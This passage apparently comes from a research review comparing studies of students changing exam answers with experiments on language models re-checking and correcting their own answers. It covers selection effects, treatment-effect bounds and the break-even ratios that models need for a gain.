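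*FoE*, a more recent study by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), found instead that later solutions turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. It compared the first complete solution in a model's working with the later ones, using Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a maths competition, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by almost three to one, whereas Kang and colleagues had found a gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same competition.

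The two studies may be measuring different things. A model can try a second method, get a wrong result, reject it and submit its first answer. Researchers who compare successive solutions would count the second one as harmful, but those who compare the first answer with the submitted one would find no change. The comparison by Kang and colleagues more directly tests whether the submitted answer is better. It suggests a small benefit, although the conflict between the studies remains unresolved.

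Reflection also explains little of the improvement that reasoning models get from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Even training a model on examples with many successful corrections didn't make it more likely to correct a wrong answer.

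A newer method, described by Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Know When to Stop*, rewards individual stretches of a model's reasoning. It divides the reasoning at each point where the model settles on an answer, then rewards the stretches that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. A model that finds the right answer and then abandons it gets credit only for the reasoning up to the right answer. This extends the idea behind Kumar and colleagues' bonus to checks that a model makes unprompted.

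Across four sets of hard maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 59.5% accuracy with the method, versus 58.1% with the best comparison method. On the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the method gained 4.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. But on AIME 2025, the Nemotron model scored 47.5% with the method, versus 50.3% with the comparison method.

All these studies of reflection tested open-weight models, nearly always on maths. The strongest commercial models of late 2026 are far more capable and may reflect differently, so the small gains and the large share of wasted checks may not apply to them.

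Models can also repair some errors that they don't notice by themselves. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, connected three open-weight models to an algebra program that checked equations as the models wrote them. When an equation was false, the program inserted a short note that gave the differing values of the two sides but not the correct step. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B.

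The program supplies outside information, so this isn't self-correction, but it does separate finding an error from fixing it. Among answers in which the program found a false equation, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points, so failure to detect errors was part of the models' problem. Many of those answers were still wrong, even after the program had identified the exact line to fix.

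## Whether exam averages describe every answer

The gains in exam studies come only from the few answers that examinees chose to change. People tend to change answers they doubt and keep those they trust, so the two sets differ from the start. Researchers call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

In 2011 three researchers argued that changing answers hurts students, and that exam studies had found the opposite because they ignored differences in ability. Their evidence soon proved unsound, but the dispute made it much clearer what researchers can learn from counting answer changes.

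### The 2011 study and its error

Van der Linden, Jeon and Ferrara called their paper *A Paradox in the Study of the Benefits of Test-Item Review*. They used a maths test of 65 questions taken by 2,555 third-grade pupils, who are usually eight or nine years old. Kim reproduces their counts:

| | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 56,587 | 11,543 |
| First answer right | 1,454 | 96,481 |

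By the usual count, the pupils made nearly eight helpful changes for every harmful one. Together they gained 10,089 marks, or about four each.

Van der Linden and colleagues thought this gain was a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population reverses inside the groups that make it up. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the paradox with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women got in, yet women did better in both faculties, at 97% against 91% in one and 33% against 20% in the other. Men did better overall because three times as many women as men applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

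In the 2011 argument, the relevant difference between pupils is ability rather than faculty. Strong and weak pupils differ in how often they are right at first and in how well they revise, so a proportion calculated across all pupils may not hold for any one of them. To allow for this, van der Linden and colleagues used item response theory, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. They reported that changing answers lowered scores at every level of ability.

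Adaptive tests choose each question according to how the examinee has done so far, and going back over earlier answers can interfere with that choice. Van der Linden and colleagues also suggested that designers of these tests might not need to allow review, because "little may be gained and much risked".

Then they found that their data files were misaligned, and they published an erratum in 2012. When they ran the model on corrected files, it failed to converge, meaning the calculation never settled on stable estimates, so the study had no result in either direction. *A Simple Answer to a Simple Question on Changing Answers* (Bridgeman, 2012) reanalysed the same data and, by Kim's account, found that changing answers helped.

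In an article published in August 2013, after the erratum, Kievit and colleagues still gave the 2011 result as a sound example of Simpson's paradox.

### What differences in ability can explain

The worry about ability is reasonable up to a point, because a ratio of eight to one across a whole year group doesn't mean that each pupil's changes have those odds.

But differences in ability can't turn a total gain in marks into a loss at every level. The Berkeley figures reverse because they are rates, and the overall rates weight the two faculties differently for men and women. Marks add up, so if pupils at every level of ability had lost marks through their changes, the total would have fallen, but it rose by 10,089. The paper's own counts therefore rule out every level having lost marks through the changes pupils actually made. A model could still produce a negative figure by estimating something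 else, such as the effect of changing answers that pupils kept.

*Modeling Answer Change Behavior* (Jeon, De Boeck and van der Linden, 2017) describes a model with separate steps for the first answer and the final one. According to *Item-Specific Factors in IRTree Models* (Meiser and Reiber, 2023), the first step is whether the first answer is right, and the second is whether a wrong first answer is corrected or a right one is kept. The probability of correcting a wrong answer corresponds to the recovery rate, and the probability of keeping a right one corresponds to one minus the harm rate, except that both probabilities can vary from pupil to pupil and from question to question.

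Jeon and colleagues found that ending with a right answer was harder for pupils who had started with a wrong one. Meiser and Reiber point out that part of this difference may come from the pupils, because those who get a question wrong at first are weaker on average than those who get it right. For technical reasons, the model sets the average ability of both groups to zero, so the gap in ability shows up as a difference in difficulty.

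The algebra is short. The chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty. If *θ* is a pupil's ability, *β* is the difficulty and *δ* is the extra ability of one group, then

(*θ* + *δ*) − *β* = *θ* − (*β* − *δ*)

The left side describes a more able group facing the same difficulty, and the right side an equally able group facing an easier task. The data fit both descriptions equally well. So even with a model built to account for ability, researchers can mistake a difference between pupils for a difference between correcting an answer and keeping one.

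### Three effects of changing an answer

Kim's *Apples to Oranges* avoids these difficulties by not modeling ability. It defines the effect of changing an answer as the mark for changing it minus the mark for keeping it, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Kim averages this effect over the answers that examinees changed (what statisticians call the average treatment effect on the treated), the answers they kept (the average treatment effect on the untreated), and all answers (the average treatment effect). The "treatment" here is changing the answer.

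True/false questions are the easiest case because they have only two options, so changing an answer always reverses the mark. The effect of changing is therefore +1 if the first answer was wrong and −1 if it was right, even for people who kept their first answer.

Suppose 100 examinees answer a true/false question, with these results:

| First → final answer | Examinees | Changed? | Mark if changed | Mark if kept | Effect of changing |
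|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 5 | Yes | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right → wrong | 3 | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 22 | No | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right → right | 70 | No | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Write WR, RW, WW and RR for the numbers in the four rows. Eight examinees changed their answers, and the average effect for them is

(WR − RW) / (WR + RW) = (5 − 3) / 8 = +0.25

The other 92 kept their answers. If they had changed, the average effect would have been

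(WW − RR) / (WW + RR) = (22 − 70) / 92 = −0.52

For all 100 together, it is

(WR + WW − RW − RR) / 100 = (5 + 22 − 3 − 70) / 100 = −0.46

Changing an answer helped the people who did it but would have hurt most of the people who didn't. The overall figure is close to the figure for kept answers because so few people changed.

For a true/false question, the effect on all answers depends only on how many first answers were right, not on how well people revise. On this question, 73% of first answers were right. If everyone switched, 27% would be right, a difference of −0.46. In general, if *a* is the first-answer accuracy, the effect is 1 − 2*a*, which is negative whenever more than half the first answers are right.

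The −0.52 average does not apply to every kept answer either. Twenty-two of the 92 examinees kept a wrong answer, and each would have gained a mark by switching. Switching every kept answer would lose many marks overall, but an examinee who doubts a particular answer may well be among the 22.

### When there are more than two options

With four or five options, someone who abandons a wrong answer may pick another wrong one. The effect on changed answers is still the average gain over all changes, including wrong-to-wrong ones. Its sign depends on whether more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong (WR − RW), the comparison exam researchers have made since the 1920s. Kim points out that this comparison therefore always gives the correct sign for changed answers, despite the criticism in the 2011 paper.

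When an examinee kept a wrong answer, nobody knows whether a switch would have been to the right option. Kim therefore calculates the two extremes. At worst, every such switch would have been to another wrong option and gained nothing, and at best, every one would have been to the right option. The true effect must lie somewhere between.

One question from a statewide maths test for fifth-graders shows how this works. It had four options, and 69,785 pupils answered it:

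- 740 changed a wrong answer to the right one.
- 111 changed the right answer to a wrong one.
- 120 changed one wrong answer to another.
- 8,728 kept a wrong answer.
- 60,086 kept the right answer.

The 971 pupils who changed their answers gained 629 marks in total, an average of 0.65 each. If the pupils who kept their answers had all changed, the 60,086 who were right would each have lost a mark, and the 8,728 who were wrong would have gained between 0 and 8,728 marks in total. The average effect on these pupils would have been between −0.87 and −0.75 marks. If the pupils who were wrong had picked at random among the other three options, a third of them would have been right, and the average effect would have been about −0.83 marks.

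Kim did the same calculation for all 53 questions, using answers from 69,806 pupils, and then for the 2011 data. The researchers who published the 2011 paper told Kim that the misalignment had not affected their table of counts.

| | Changed answers | Kept answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false example | +0.25 | −0.52 | −0.46 |
| Fifth-grade test, one question | +0.65 | −0.87 to −0.75 | −0.85 to −0.73 |
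| Fifth-grade test, average of 53 questions | +0.40 | −0.60 to −0.20 | −0.57 to −0.18 |
| Third-grade test from the 2011 paper | +0.15 to +0.78 | −1.00 to −0.26 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The third-grade test has a range even for changed answers because the published counts don't separate wrong answers that pupils kept from those they changed to another wrong answer. The low figure of +0.15 assumes that pupils changed all 56,587 answers that started and ended wrong. They almost certainly didn't, so the true figure is probably much nearer +0.78.

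On average, pupils in both tests gained marks on the answers they changed and would have lost marks by changing the rest. But the results varied between questions, and on three of the 53 fifth-grade questions, even the pupils who chose to change their answers gained nothing on average or lost marks.

The size of the gains also calls for caution because the fifth-grade data may include tampering. The data come from a handbook on detecting cheating in tests, and researchers who study erasures are often looking for cheating. Van der Linden and Jeon (2012), in *Modeling Answer Changes on Test Items*, built a related model mainly to find suspicious patterns, such as those left by teachers who alter their pupils' answer sheets after a test. These teachers change wrong answers to right ones, so any tampering would make the pupils' own changes look more helpful than they were.

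Kim argues that the three effects resolve the old debate because researchers who found a benefit were looking at changed answers, while the negative effect in the 2011 paper fits the answers pupils kept, or all answers together. This is rather generous to the 2011 paper, whose negative result came from faulty data. It also gives too much importance to the effect on all answers. No one has advised examinees to abandon every first answer, and a loss from doing so is no reason to avoid changing an answer they doubt. Kim advises examinees to "do whatever they believe to be true", whether that means changing an answer or keeping it.

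### Reviewing without changing

The practical question is usually whether students should review their answers. A teacher can tell a class to do this but can't sensibly order it to change its answers, and a test designer can allow or forbid review. In *Apples to Oranges*, Kim argues that the average effect of changing answers doesn't determine the effect of reviewing them. Kim therefore objects both to Van der Linden and colleagues, who argued against allowing review because they thought changing did harm, and to Liu and colleagues, who argued for allowing it because their GRE study found gains from changing.

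Reviewing answers can lower scores even when it leads to more changes and changing would help on average. Suppose ten examinees answer a true/false question and six get it wrong. If all ten changed their answers, six would gain a mark and four would lose one, an average gain of 0.2 marks per examinee. Now suppose all ten review their answers. The six who are wrong are confident and keep theirs, while the four who are right doubt themselves and switch, so the group loses four marks.

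*Apples to Oranges* concludes that studies of answer changing offer no evidence about reviewing and that only an experiment could settle the matter. Kim (2019), in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams*, learns somewhat more about reviewing from ordinary answer sheets.

The difficulty is that an unchanged answer may or may not have had a second look. But nobody changes an answer without looking at it, and a second look that ends in keeping the answer leaves the mark as it was. For the answers that examinees did review, the total effect is therefore the number of repairs minus the number of spoiled answers:

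effect on reviewed answers = (WR − RW) / number of reviewed answers

In the true/false example, the average gain per reviewed answer is 2 marks divided by the number of answers reviewed, which is unknown. The average would be 0.10 marks if examinees reviewed 20 answers and 0.02 if they reviewed all 100, but it is positive however many they reviewed.

In computer logs from the US medical licensing exam that Ouyang and colleagues studied, the average candidate reopened 16 questions in a block and gained 0.19 marks. These candidates gained about one mark for every 84 questions they reopened, or one for every seven answers they changed. The figure for reopened questions is more useful to someone deciding whether to spend the last ten minutes going back over a section, while the figure for changed answers applies once they have gone back and found a better answer.

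### Answers that nobody reviewed

The effect of making everyone review everything also depends on answers that nobody looked at again. Two groups of examinees matter here. Some had a wrong answer that they would have repaired if they had reviewed it, and some had a right answer that they would have spoiled. Call their shares of all examinees *u* and *v*, and let WR, RW, WW and RR now stand for shares as well. Then

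effect of reviewing on all answers = WR − RW + *u* − *v*

The first two terms can be read from the answer sheet. The other two describe things that never happened, so Kim again works out the extremes. At worst, *u* is zero and *v* includes everyone who kept a right answer, and at best, *v* is zero and *u* includes everyone who kept a wrong one. In the true/false example, the effect of having everyone review could be anything from −0.68 to +0.24. For the examinees who didn't review alone, it could be anything from −1 to +1, so the data don't narrow the range of possible effects.

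Kim assumes that *u* is larger than *v*, meaning that reviewing the neglected answers would fix more of them than it would harm. This narrows the range for the example to between +0.02 and +0.24, so reviewing every answer helps. Kim thinks the assumption is likely to hold when examinees are doing their best, but acknowledges that it can't be tested from answer sheets.

Kim's assumption applies the break-even rule to the answers that nobody reviewed. If 90% of those answers are right, the recovery rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate. Examinees probably skip the answers they feel surest of, so there are few mistakes to find. But people seldom abandon an answer they feel sure of, so the harm rate should be tiny too. The assumption seems reasonable for examinees who are free to leave an answer alone. It would be much less safe if someone insisted to them that there must be a mistake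 somewhere.

### Fifty-two questions and one exception

Kim examined answer changes on a statewide maths test taken by 71,902 fourth-graders. On 52 of the 53 questions, more pupils changed a wrong answer to the right one than a right answer to a wrong one, so the changes raised the average score on those questions.

Without the extra assumption, all 53 ranges included zero, so the data couldn't show whether having every pupil review their answer would have helped or hurt on any question. With the assumption, the effect was positive on the same 52 questions.

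Question 38 was the exception. When pupils reviewed it, 595 corrected a wrong answer and 1,238 spoiled a right one, a net loss of 643 marks. With numbers this large, chance is not a plausible explanation. Even under the assumption, however, marks on question 38 might have risen or fallen if every pupil had reviewed it, because those who didn't could have corrected enough wrong answers to outweigh the loss.

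Kim didn't have the text of question 38 and couldn't explain the result. The question may have had a wrong option that grew more tempting the longer pupils thought about it, or the question itself may have been faulty. Such cases are rare, but Kim notes a similar one in the data that Jeon and colleagues used. No pupil could have known in advance that question 38 was different, so it is hardly a reason to stop reviewing. But it shows that the usual result depends partly on the questions, and that a pupil can have good odds over a whole test but bad odds on one part of it.

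Kim's counts also include slips of the hand that pupils corrected at once. Ouyang and colleagues left such corrections out, which may partly explain why the ratio they found of helpful to harmful changes was much lower than the third-graders'. A scanner can also misread the marks of a pupil who changes from A to B and back to A, since B may look like the first answer. Kim thinks this matters little, because Mathews found in 1929 that only 2.5% of changes were of this kind.

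### An experiment on permission to review

An experiment can avoid the problem of unseen reviewing by controlling who may review. *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computerized Fixed-Item Vocabulary Tests* (Vispoel, 2000) compared examinees who could go back over their answers with examinees who couldn't. Kim says the examinees were randomly assigned to the two conditions.

The examinees who could review their answers behaved like those in other studies. They changed 3.63% of their answers and made 2.25 helpful changes for every harmful one. Of those who changed anything, 2.44 improved for every one who got worse. Yet their final scores did not differ significantly from those of the examinees who could not review. Vispoel's earlier study, *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computer-adaptive and Self-adaptive Vocabulary Tests*, also found clear gains from the changes but no significant difference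 in estimated ability between the two conditions.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the expected difference was very small. Changes on 3.63% of answers at that ratio would have raised the average score by only 1.4 percentage points, even if none of the changes in the 2000 study went from one wrong answer to another. People's vocabularies differ by far more than that. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, an experimenter would need about 1,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that reviewing does nothing.

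The two groups may also have approached the test differently. People who know they can't come back may take more care the first time, while people who know they can may leave a doubtful answer for later. If so, forbidding review would improve first answers and offset some of the lost corrections. An advantage of the experiment is that it includes this effect, which would not show up in a count of changes within the review group because the count takes first answers as given. However, Kim warns that people who are forbidden to review may not behave as they would in an ordinary exam.

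Allowing examinees to review their answers made the test take 35% longer in the 2000 study and 41% longer in the earlier one. Most examinees still wanted the option. In the 2000 study, the desire for it was strongest among anxious examinees, but more able examinees gained the most from it. In the earlier study, there was no reliable evidence that anxiety changed the effect of review on scores.

### A model that must review everything

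None of these exam studies discusses language models, so what follows is an inference from them. A model told to re-check every question is in the position of an examinee who must review every answer. Ordinary exam data don't measure the effect of reviewing every answer, because examinees choose which ones to review.

The good record of answer changes in exams is therefore weak evidence that a model will gain from re-checking. A researcher would have to assume both that reviewing the answers that test-takers left unreviewed does more good than harm, which is Kim's untestable assumption, and that a model reviews in the same way as a person. The second assumption is riskier, because researchers in several of the model experiments told the model to find problems, which is close to insisting that there must be a mistake.

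Poor results from models don't count against the exam evidence either. A student who goes back to three doubtful answers is doing a different task from a model that has to reconsider 3,000 answers, most of them right.

An advantage of studying models is that researchers can measure the effect of reviewing without any assumption. Kim remarks that the problem would be straightforward if every examinee reviewed every answer, because the first answers would give the scores without review and the final answers the scores with it. Re-checking experiments with models meet that condition by design, so the hidden groups *u* and *v* are included in the counts of repaired and spoiled answers, and the effect of reviewing all answers is the change in accuracy.

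On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B changed 281 answers and lost 37 marks, or 0.13 per change, whereas examinees in the 75 pooled exam studies gained 0.36 per change. Some of the model's changes may only reflect answers that the scoring script couldn't read. But if the counts are right, the model did worse than examinees even on the answers it chose to change, and its loss didn't come simply from having to re-check every answer.

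People can also improve when they have to review every answer. The online workers in Tao and colleagues' two-pass study did, and so did the students who answered Hardy and colleagues' geology questions twice. These studies are much smaller than the exam studies, but they match the model experiments better than any exam does. Compulsory review is therefore not enough to explain why models often fail to improve, but it does mean that an exam average can't be used to predict how they will do.

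Kim's definition of reviewing excludes anything an examinee thinks before marking the first answer. The same definition excludes much of the checking done by a reasoning model, which may check its working several times before it submits anything. The measured effect of a second pass is therefore the effect of one more check after those. A model that has already caught its easy mistakes may gain little from the extra pass, even if its earlier checks helped a lot.

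## Which answers get changed

Re-checking answers works best when people doubt only the ones they got wrong. The same is true of a language model, because it still selects which answers to replace even when it has to re-check them all.

To correct a wrong answer, the examinee or model must both doubt it and find the right one.

### Marking doubtful answers during an exam

Couchman and colleagues (2016) mainly wanted to know whether students can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In one study, students marked their exam answers as known or guessed. In a second study, students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

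The marks helped predict which answers were right. Couchman reports in The Conversation that when students kept the answers they were least sure of, they were wrong more than half the time. Richmond adds in *The First Instinct Fallacy*, a summary for teachers, that guesses turned out better when students changed them than when they kept them. Changing a guess also worked out better than changing an answer marked as known. In the second study, the ratings again separated right answers from wrong ones, and the answers students kept were right more often than not.

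Couchman and colleagues concluded that students should consider revising an answer if they recorded low confidence in it, but not if they recorded high confidence. Geoff Sutton's *First instinct fallacy* (2022) quotes this conclusion.

A first answer that is probably wrong can still be the best one available. Suppose a guess on a four-option question has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, so a student who switches to one of them at random has only a 20% chance. Low confidence is therefore a reason to reread the question rather than to switch.

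Couchman argues that a written record works better than memory because people quickly forget how sure they were once they move on to the next question. Couchman's evidence is that students judged single answers well during the exam but their overall performance badly afterwards.

This supports the argument only indirectly. Judging a whole exam is a different task from judging one answer, so students might do it worse even with a perfect memory. A direct test would have every student rate their confidence in each answer, then hide the ratings from half of them during review. Still, marking doubtful answers takes little effort, and a student who has to guess which questions to reopen loses time.

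Stylianou-Georgiou and Papanastasiou (2017), in *Answer changing in testing situations*, reached a more cautious conclusion from a final exam in educational psychology. They found that students' monitoring of their own answers can guide changes when something in the test draws attention to useful cues, but they call answer changing a "tricky" strategy.

The geology experiments by Hardy and colleagues show how well students can tell which of their answers to doubt. In the first experiment, students changed 46 of their 840 answers on the second pass. Of those changes, 23 went from wrong to right, 15 from one wrong answer to another, and 8 from right to wrong. About two-thirds of the first answers had been right, so the students changed roughly 14% of their wrong answers and 1.4% of their right ones. A wrong answer was nearly ten times as likely to be changed as a right one.

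Confidence helps explain this. When a student rated their confidence in an answer one point higher than usual on a five-point scale, the odds that the answer was right doubled and the odds that the student would change it fell by 45%. Students rarely doubted a right answer, but they were not very good at noticing mistakes and left about 86% of their wrong answers unchanged.

### Strong and weak candidates

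Better-prepared candidates might be better at sensing which answers are wrong. In the US medical licensing data, Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates who failed, those who passed by up to one standard deviation, and those who passed by more. The table gives averages for one block of the exam. The last two rows are calculated from the others and leave out the few answers that candidates changed and then changed back.

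| | High scorers | Middle scorers | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 13,405 | 11,917 | 2,508 |
| Questions reopened | 17.9 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| Wrong-to-right changes | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Right-to-wrong changes | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Wrong-to-wrong changes | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Wrong-to-right per right-to-wrong | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Share of changed answers that began wrong | 71% | 71% | 72% |
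| Share of those that became right | 66% | 58% | 50% |

Strong candidates had a better ratio (1.58) than those who failed (1.28). In every group, about 71% of the changed answers had been wrong. The ratios differed because high scorers who changed a wrong answer found the right one about two-thirds of the time, while failing candidates did so only half the time.

High scorers showed some skill at choosing which answers to change. They had fewer wrong answers, so if they had chosen at random, a smaller share of the answers they changed would have been wrong. Instead, their share was the same as the weaker candidates'.

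High scorers also reopened about 50% more questions than failing candidates did, but they didn't change more answers. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that weaker candidates may need most of the hour just to finish the block. If so, telling them to review more would do little to help.

Even the failing candidates gained from their changes on average. Weak students therefore have no reason to rule out changing answers, but they can expect a smaller benefit from each change.

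The time candidates spent revisiting a question barely predicted whether changing their answer would help. After adjusting for ability and question difficulty, Ouyang and colleagues found that candidates spent 44.0 seconds when they changed a wrong answer to a right one, 46.4 seconds when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, and 50.4 seconds when they changed one wrong answer to another. The 2.4-second gap between the first two is statistically reliable because there were so many candidates, but it is too small to use during an exam.

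In the anatomy course studied by Crabtree and colleagues, by contrast, harmful changes took more than two minutes and helpful ones 45 seconds. Procop and colleagues suggest that examinees could treat a long deliberation as a warning. They also report that wrong-to-wrong changes in that course took as long as harmful ones, and that the difference in times disappeared when students changed an answer more than once. The licensing study found very little difference after adjusting for question difficulty, so difficulty may account for much of the gap in the anatomy course.

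### Where models make their revisions

Tao and colleagues compared how often models revised wrong and right answers, averaging over ten runs. On the multiple-choice maths task, the five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. A ratio of 1 means that a model revised wrong and right answers equally often.

In maths, some models were at least as good as the students in Hardy and colleagues' study at revising wrong answers rather than right ones, which contradicts the idea that models cannot detect their own mistakes. The low figures for film ratings are less surprising, because a model that infers a rating of seven out of ten from a review when the reviewer gave eight has made no mistake that rereading would reveal.

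Yet the models' maths scores barely moved. To see why, let *a* be first-answer accuracy and *f* the chance that a revised wrong answer becomes right. On a question with one correct option, revising a right answer always loses a mark. Putting this into the break-even rule shows how many times as often a model must revise wrong answers as right ones before its score rises:

ratio needed = *a* / ((1 − *a*) × *f*)

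To gain marks, a model with 50% accuracy that corrects a third of the wrong answers it changes must be more than 3 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 80% accuracy it must be more than 12 times as likely, and at 95% more than 57 times. A model can therefore be much more likely to change wrong answers than right ones and still lose marks, especially on easy questions, which fits the larger losses on easy MatSciBench problems.

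The geology students started at 67% accuracy, and about 60% of their revised wrong answers became right, so they needed a ratio of only about 3.3 and achieved nearly 10. Most of the models in the maths task started with higher accuracy, and a separate test showed that they were often poor at finding a correct replacement.

In that test, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, without giving the correct option. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers, but GPT-4o corrected only 33.4% of its wrong ones. Guessing among the other three options would have corrected 33.3%. If GPT-4o does no better when it revises unprompted, it needs a ratio of about 12. The required ratio may be lower, since a model that changes an answer unprompted may already have found a better one.

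In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied doubting an answer separately from replacing it. They put 7,227 trivia questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer.

Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it was about 16 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

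This result is better than most earlier experiments with factual questions would suggest. A model with Gemma's accuracy and success rate needs a ratio of a little over nine under the formula, so 16 should be enough for a gain. Kumaran and colleagues compare the process to how people can fail to recall a name but still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

### Predicting which right answers a model will abandon

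A model's confidence might predict which of its correct answers it will later abandon and which it will keep. Lee tested this only on questions the model had answered correctly, using pushback, in which a user doubts the answer without giving a reason.

Lee scored the predictions using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen answer that the model abandoned was ranked as being at greater risk than a randomly chosen answer that it kept. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

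Suppose a model gave two abandoned answers with 60% and 90% confidence, and three kept answers with 70%, 85% and 95%. The AUROC measures how well low confidence predicts abandonment by comparing each abandoned answer with each kept one, which makes six pairs. The 60% answer is below all three kept answers, but the 90% answer is below only the one at 95%. The abandoned answer therefore has lower confidence in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

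Lee measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. Confidence alone had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.80 for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 7B. Lee then trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the model just before it answers. Combining this classifier with confidence raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs, reaching 0.84 at best.

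The smallest run showed no improvement, but it contained only 58 abandoned answers, which may have been too few to train on. The hidden states alone never did significantly better than confidence, though they seem to add a little information that confidence misses.

Even when Qwen3-4B had given a right answer at least 90% probability, it abandoned that answer 11.3% of the time when it had room for a full reply. Its harm rate for all right answers was 13.6%, so a rule protecting only answers below 90% would have missed most of the harm. A higher cut-off might work better, since confidence ranks the answers reasonably well, as measured by AUROC.

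A more serious difficulty is that low confidence marks both the right answers a model is most likely to change to wrong ones and the answers most likely to be wrong already. Skipping the re-check whenever confidence is low would protect some right answers but prevent many possible corrections. Lee's prediction avoids this problem because it applies only to right answers, but in real use nobody knows which answers are right.

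### Whether stronger models correct more of their mistakes

Strong medical candidates corrected more mistakes than weak ones, even though they had fewer to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports the opposite for language models and calls it the accuracy–correction paradox. Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K arithmetic problems, collected each model's wrong answers and asked that model to verify and correct them. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

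| | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | 94.0% | 70.4% | 66.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 148 | 168 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 5 | 43 | 45 |
| Recovery rate | 16.7% (6–35%) | 29.1% (22–37%) | 26.8% (20–34%) |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 56.7% | 10.1% | 81.5% |

The paradox depends on DeepSeek having repaired only five of its 30 errors. The two weaker models together repaired about 28% of theirs. If DeepSeek's true recovery rate were also 28%, it would repair five or fewer out of 30 about one time in eight, so chance could explain its low rate. Of the two models with larger samples, the more accurate one had a slightly higher recovery rate.

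Li's explanation is that strong models make deeper errors. A weak model may get a multiplication wrong, which it can easily redo, while a strong model's mistakes mostly come from misreading a problem or reasoning badly about it. In Li's data, calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit this explanation. Only 37% of its errors were calculation errors, so it should have repaired fewer than GPT-3.5, but it repaired slightly more. The labels are also doubtful because each model classified its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not label the error as a misunderstanding. The labels can't cover all 30 of DeepSeek's errors, because Li attributes 44% to misreading and no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%. The three percentages for DeepSeek would fit a sample of nine.

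The idea may still be partly right. A model that solves 94% of a set of problems gets only the hardest ones wrong, while a weaker model also fails on many easier ones. This is another selection effect, which could lower a strong model's recovery rate even if it were better at correcting any given mistake. To separate this effect from differences in the ability to correct mistakes, a researcher would have to compare models on the same wrong answers.

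People face the same disadvantage, since strong candidates also tend to miss the harder questions, but it doesn't always cancel out the advantage of knowing more. High scorers on the licensing exam repaired more errors than the candidates who failed, despite making fewer, so their recovery rate must have been higher.

When Tao and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong, the stronger models generally corrected a larger share of their errors. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest first-answer accuracy, corrected 41.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37.2%. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B, the two weakest, each corrected about 17%, less than they would have by guessing among the other options. More accurate models also tended to have higher recovery rates on Stav and colleagues' satisfiability puzzles. But Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo corrected a much smaller share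 of its arithmetic errors than Llama3-8B-Instruct did.

Strong models seem to correct themselves well when they can check an answer easily or know for certain that it is wrong, so these results don't support a general rule that weaker models are better at self-correction. Strong models make few mistakes on grade-school arithmetic, and the ones that remain may be unusually hard to correct.

Li's figures for recognising errors are also hard to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers but repaired 43, so it must have corrected many answers that it had approved when asked separately. It may simply have solved those problems again and got a different result. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors, but Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

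The same omission affects the results of repeated checking. With up to three rounds of checking, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its wrong answers, Claude 60.8% and DeepSeek 20.0%. Some of that improvement may come from having more attempts at the problem, and the experiment didn't measure how many right answers three rounds would have made wrong.

### Choosing revisions in advance

A student who marks doubtful answers and rechecks only those is using a simple gate, a rule for deciding from the first answer alone whether to revise. Zhang built gates for language models. The model's second answer replaced its first only if the gate allowed a revision. Because the gate uses only the first answer, the second pass can be skipped when a revision isn't allowed.

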